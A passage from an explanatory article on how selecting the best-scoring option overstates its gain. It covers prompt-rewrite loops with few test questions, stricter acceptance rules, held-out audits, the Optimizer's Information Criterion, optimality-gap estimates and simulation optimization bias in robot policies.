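A single round overstates the best rewrite's gain, on average, by the expected disappointment from the earlier formula plus the average of the error that all four rewrites share. The shared error includes the error in the current version's score, because the loop measures every rewrite against that version. Suppose the rewrites' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 16 questions, their individual errors might have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, and the formula gives an overstatement of 5.1 points. With 256 questions, the standard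 deviation of the errors falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement to 0.6.

The shared error averages zero on new questions, but when questions are reused, the current version has often won partly through luck, and a new rewrite has to beat that lucky score. This may make the loop more cautious than it appears, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. For rewrites accepted in the first round, with 16 questions, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, compared with the 9.0 they calculated after allowing for acceptance. When a rewrite replaced a version that had itself won on the same questions, the overstatement was 5.2 points, compared with a calculated 9.7. The difference is consistent with lock-in, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

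Smaller errors at each step can still add up. Relative to the starting version's error, the current version's score after 11 to 20 rounds was 13.6 points too high with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

Hu and Tang compared the simple rule, which accepts any measured improvement, with three stricter ones:

- McNemar's test accepts a rewrite only if its improvement is statistically significant.
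- A Bayesian gate shrinks the measured gains, using a prior from earlier runs, and accepts a rewrite only if its gain is still positive.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half the questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.

None of them beat the simple rule overall. With 16 questions, final true accuracy was 2.1 points lower with the Bayesian gate (standard error 1.1) and 1.6 points lower with select-then-confirm (standard error 1.2). McNemar's test did much worse on a question-classification task, losing 7.4 points with a smaller model and 12.3 with a larger one. It rejected many real improvements because there were rarely enough questions to confirm them.

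Select-then-confirm resembles the double estimator, but the confirming half of the questions is fresh only in the first round. In later rounds, the current version has already been selected using both halves. Splitting the questions also makes each choice noisier, because each score is based on fewer questions.

A separate audit worked better for reporting progress. It scored only the starting version and the version after 19 rounds, on 64 questions the loop had never used. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The audit required about a tenth as much evaluation as the loop itself. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains. The audit also remains unbiased only while nobody uses it to decide which version to keep.

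The same optimism affects more elaborate systems. With 16 validation questions, the prompt optimizer GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points on the classification task, but the real gain was 19.2. On a set of mathematics problems, it reported a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse than the original. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so this does not cast doubt on them.

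### Correcting the forecast without holding data back

Data kept aside for testing can't improve the choice. Iyengar and colleagues derived a correction, the Optimizer's Information Criterion (OIC), that leaves all the data available for the choice. It works with estimated costs, which are usually too low before correction.

Suppose a robot has to set down a block on a line before a mark appears there, and its loss is the squared distance between the block and the mark. The mark's position varies with a standard deviation of 10. The robot places the block at the mean of 25 recorded positions. Its average loss is 96 on those recordings and 104 on new positions, because the mean was calculated from the recordings and so lies closer to them.

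OIC adds the correction

−(1/n) × average of (slope × influence)

where n is the number of observations. The slope is how fast the cost for one observation changes as the decision changes. The influence describes how that observation moves the decision. If an observation pulls the decision in the direction that lowers its own cost, the product is negative and the correction raises the estimate.

In this example, the slope for a mark at position ξ and a block at x is 2(x − ξ), and the influence is ξ − x. With the true variance of 100, the correction is 2 × 100/25 = 8, which is the gap between 96 and 104. A robot that estimates the variance from the same recordings would add 7.7 on average, for an average forecast of 103.7.

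Cross-validation gives similar results here. Leave-one-out estimates average 104.2 but require 25 separate choices. Five-fold estimates average 105 because each choice uses only 20 positions. These calculations are quick for a mean, but OIC can save a lot of time when each choice is a long optimization. Iyengar and colleagues prove that OIC's remaining bias shrinks faster than 1/n under their conditions, and that the formula holds even if the decision comes from an incorrect model of the data.

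One of these conditions is that the expected cost is smooth and curved around the solution, so OIC doesn't apply to picking the top score from a list of 1,000 plans. OIC also requires knowing what every possible decision would have cost on every observation. A recorded mark position gives the cost of placing the block anywhere. But a refugee's record shows the outcome in only one city, and a recorded push doesn't show what a harder push would have done. If a model fills in the missing outcomes, OIC can't detect the model's systematic errors.

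### Estimating the regret from fresh samples

Mak, Morton and Wood showed in 1999 how to turn the optimizer's optimism into a check on the quality of a decision. They estimated the optimality gap, which is the regret compared with the best possible decision. The method has three steps:

1. Draw a fresh sample and compute the average cost of the proposed decision on it. This is unbiased.
2. Find the decision with the lowest average cost on the same sample. Its cost there is, on average, no higher than the lowest true cost.
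3. Subtract the second number from the first.

On average, the difference between the results of the two steps is at least the true regret. In the example with the mark, the best possible position has an expected cost of 100, so the robot's choice, at 104, has a regret of 4. With 25 fresh positions, the first step averages 104 and the second 96, so the difference averages 8. With 100 fresh positions, it averages 5. Repeating the procedure on several samples gives a confidence limit for the regret.

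Muratore and colleagues adapted the method to robot policies trained in simulators with randomly varied physical properties, such as mass and friction. They use the term "simulation optimization bias" for the overestimate of a policy's performance that comes from evaluating it in the simulators it trained in. A large estimated gap can indicate that the policy needs to train on more variations.

For a robot policy, the second step requires training a new policy on each fresh set of simulators, which is harder than taking a mean. If that training doesn't find the best policy, the estimated gap can be too small. The fresh simulators also come from the same family as the old ones. If the block cannot tip over in any of them, a policy that pushes hard can have a gap close to zero and still fail on the real table.
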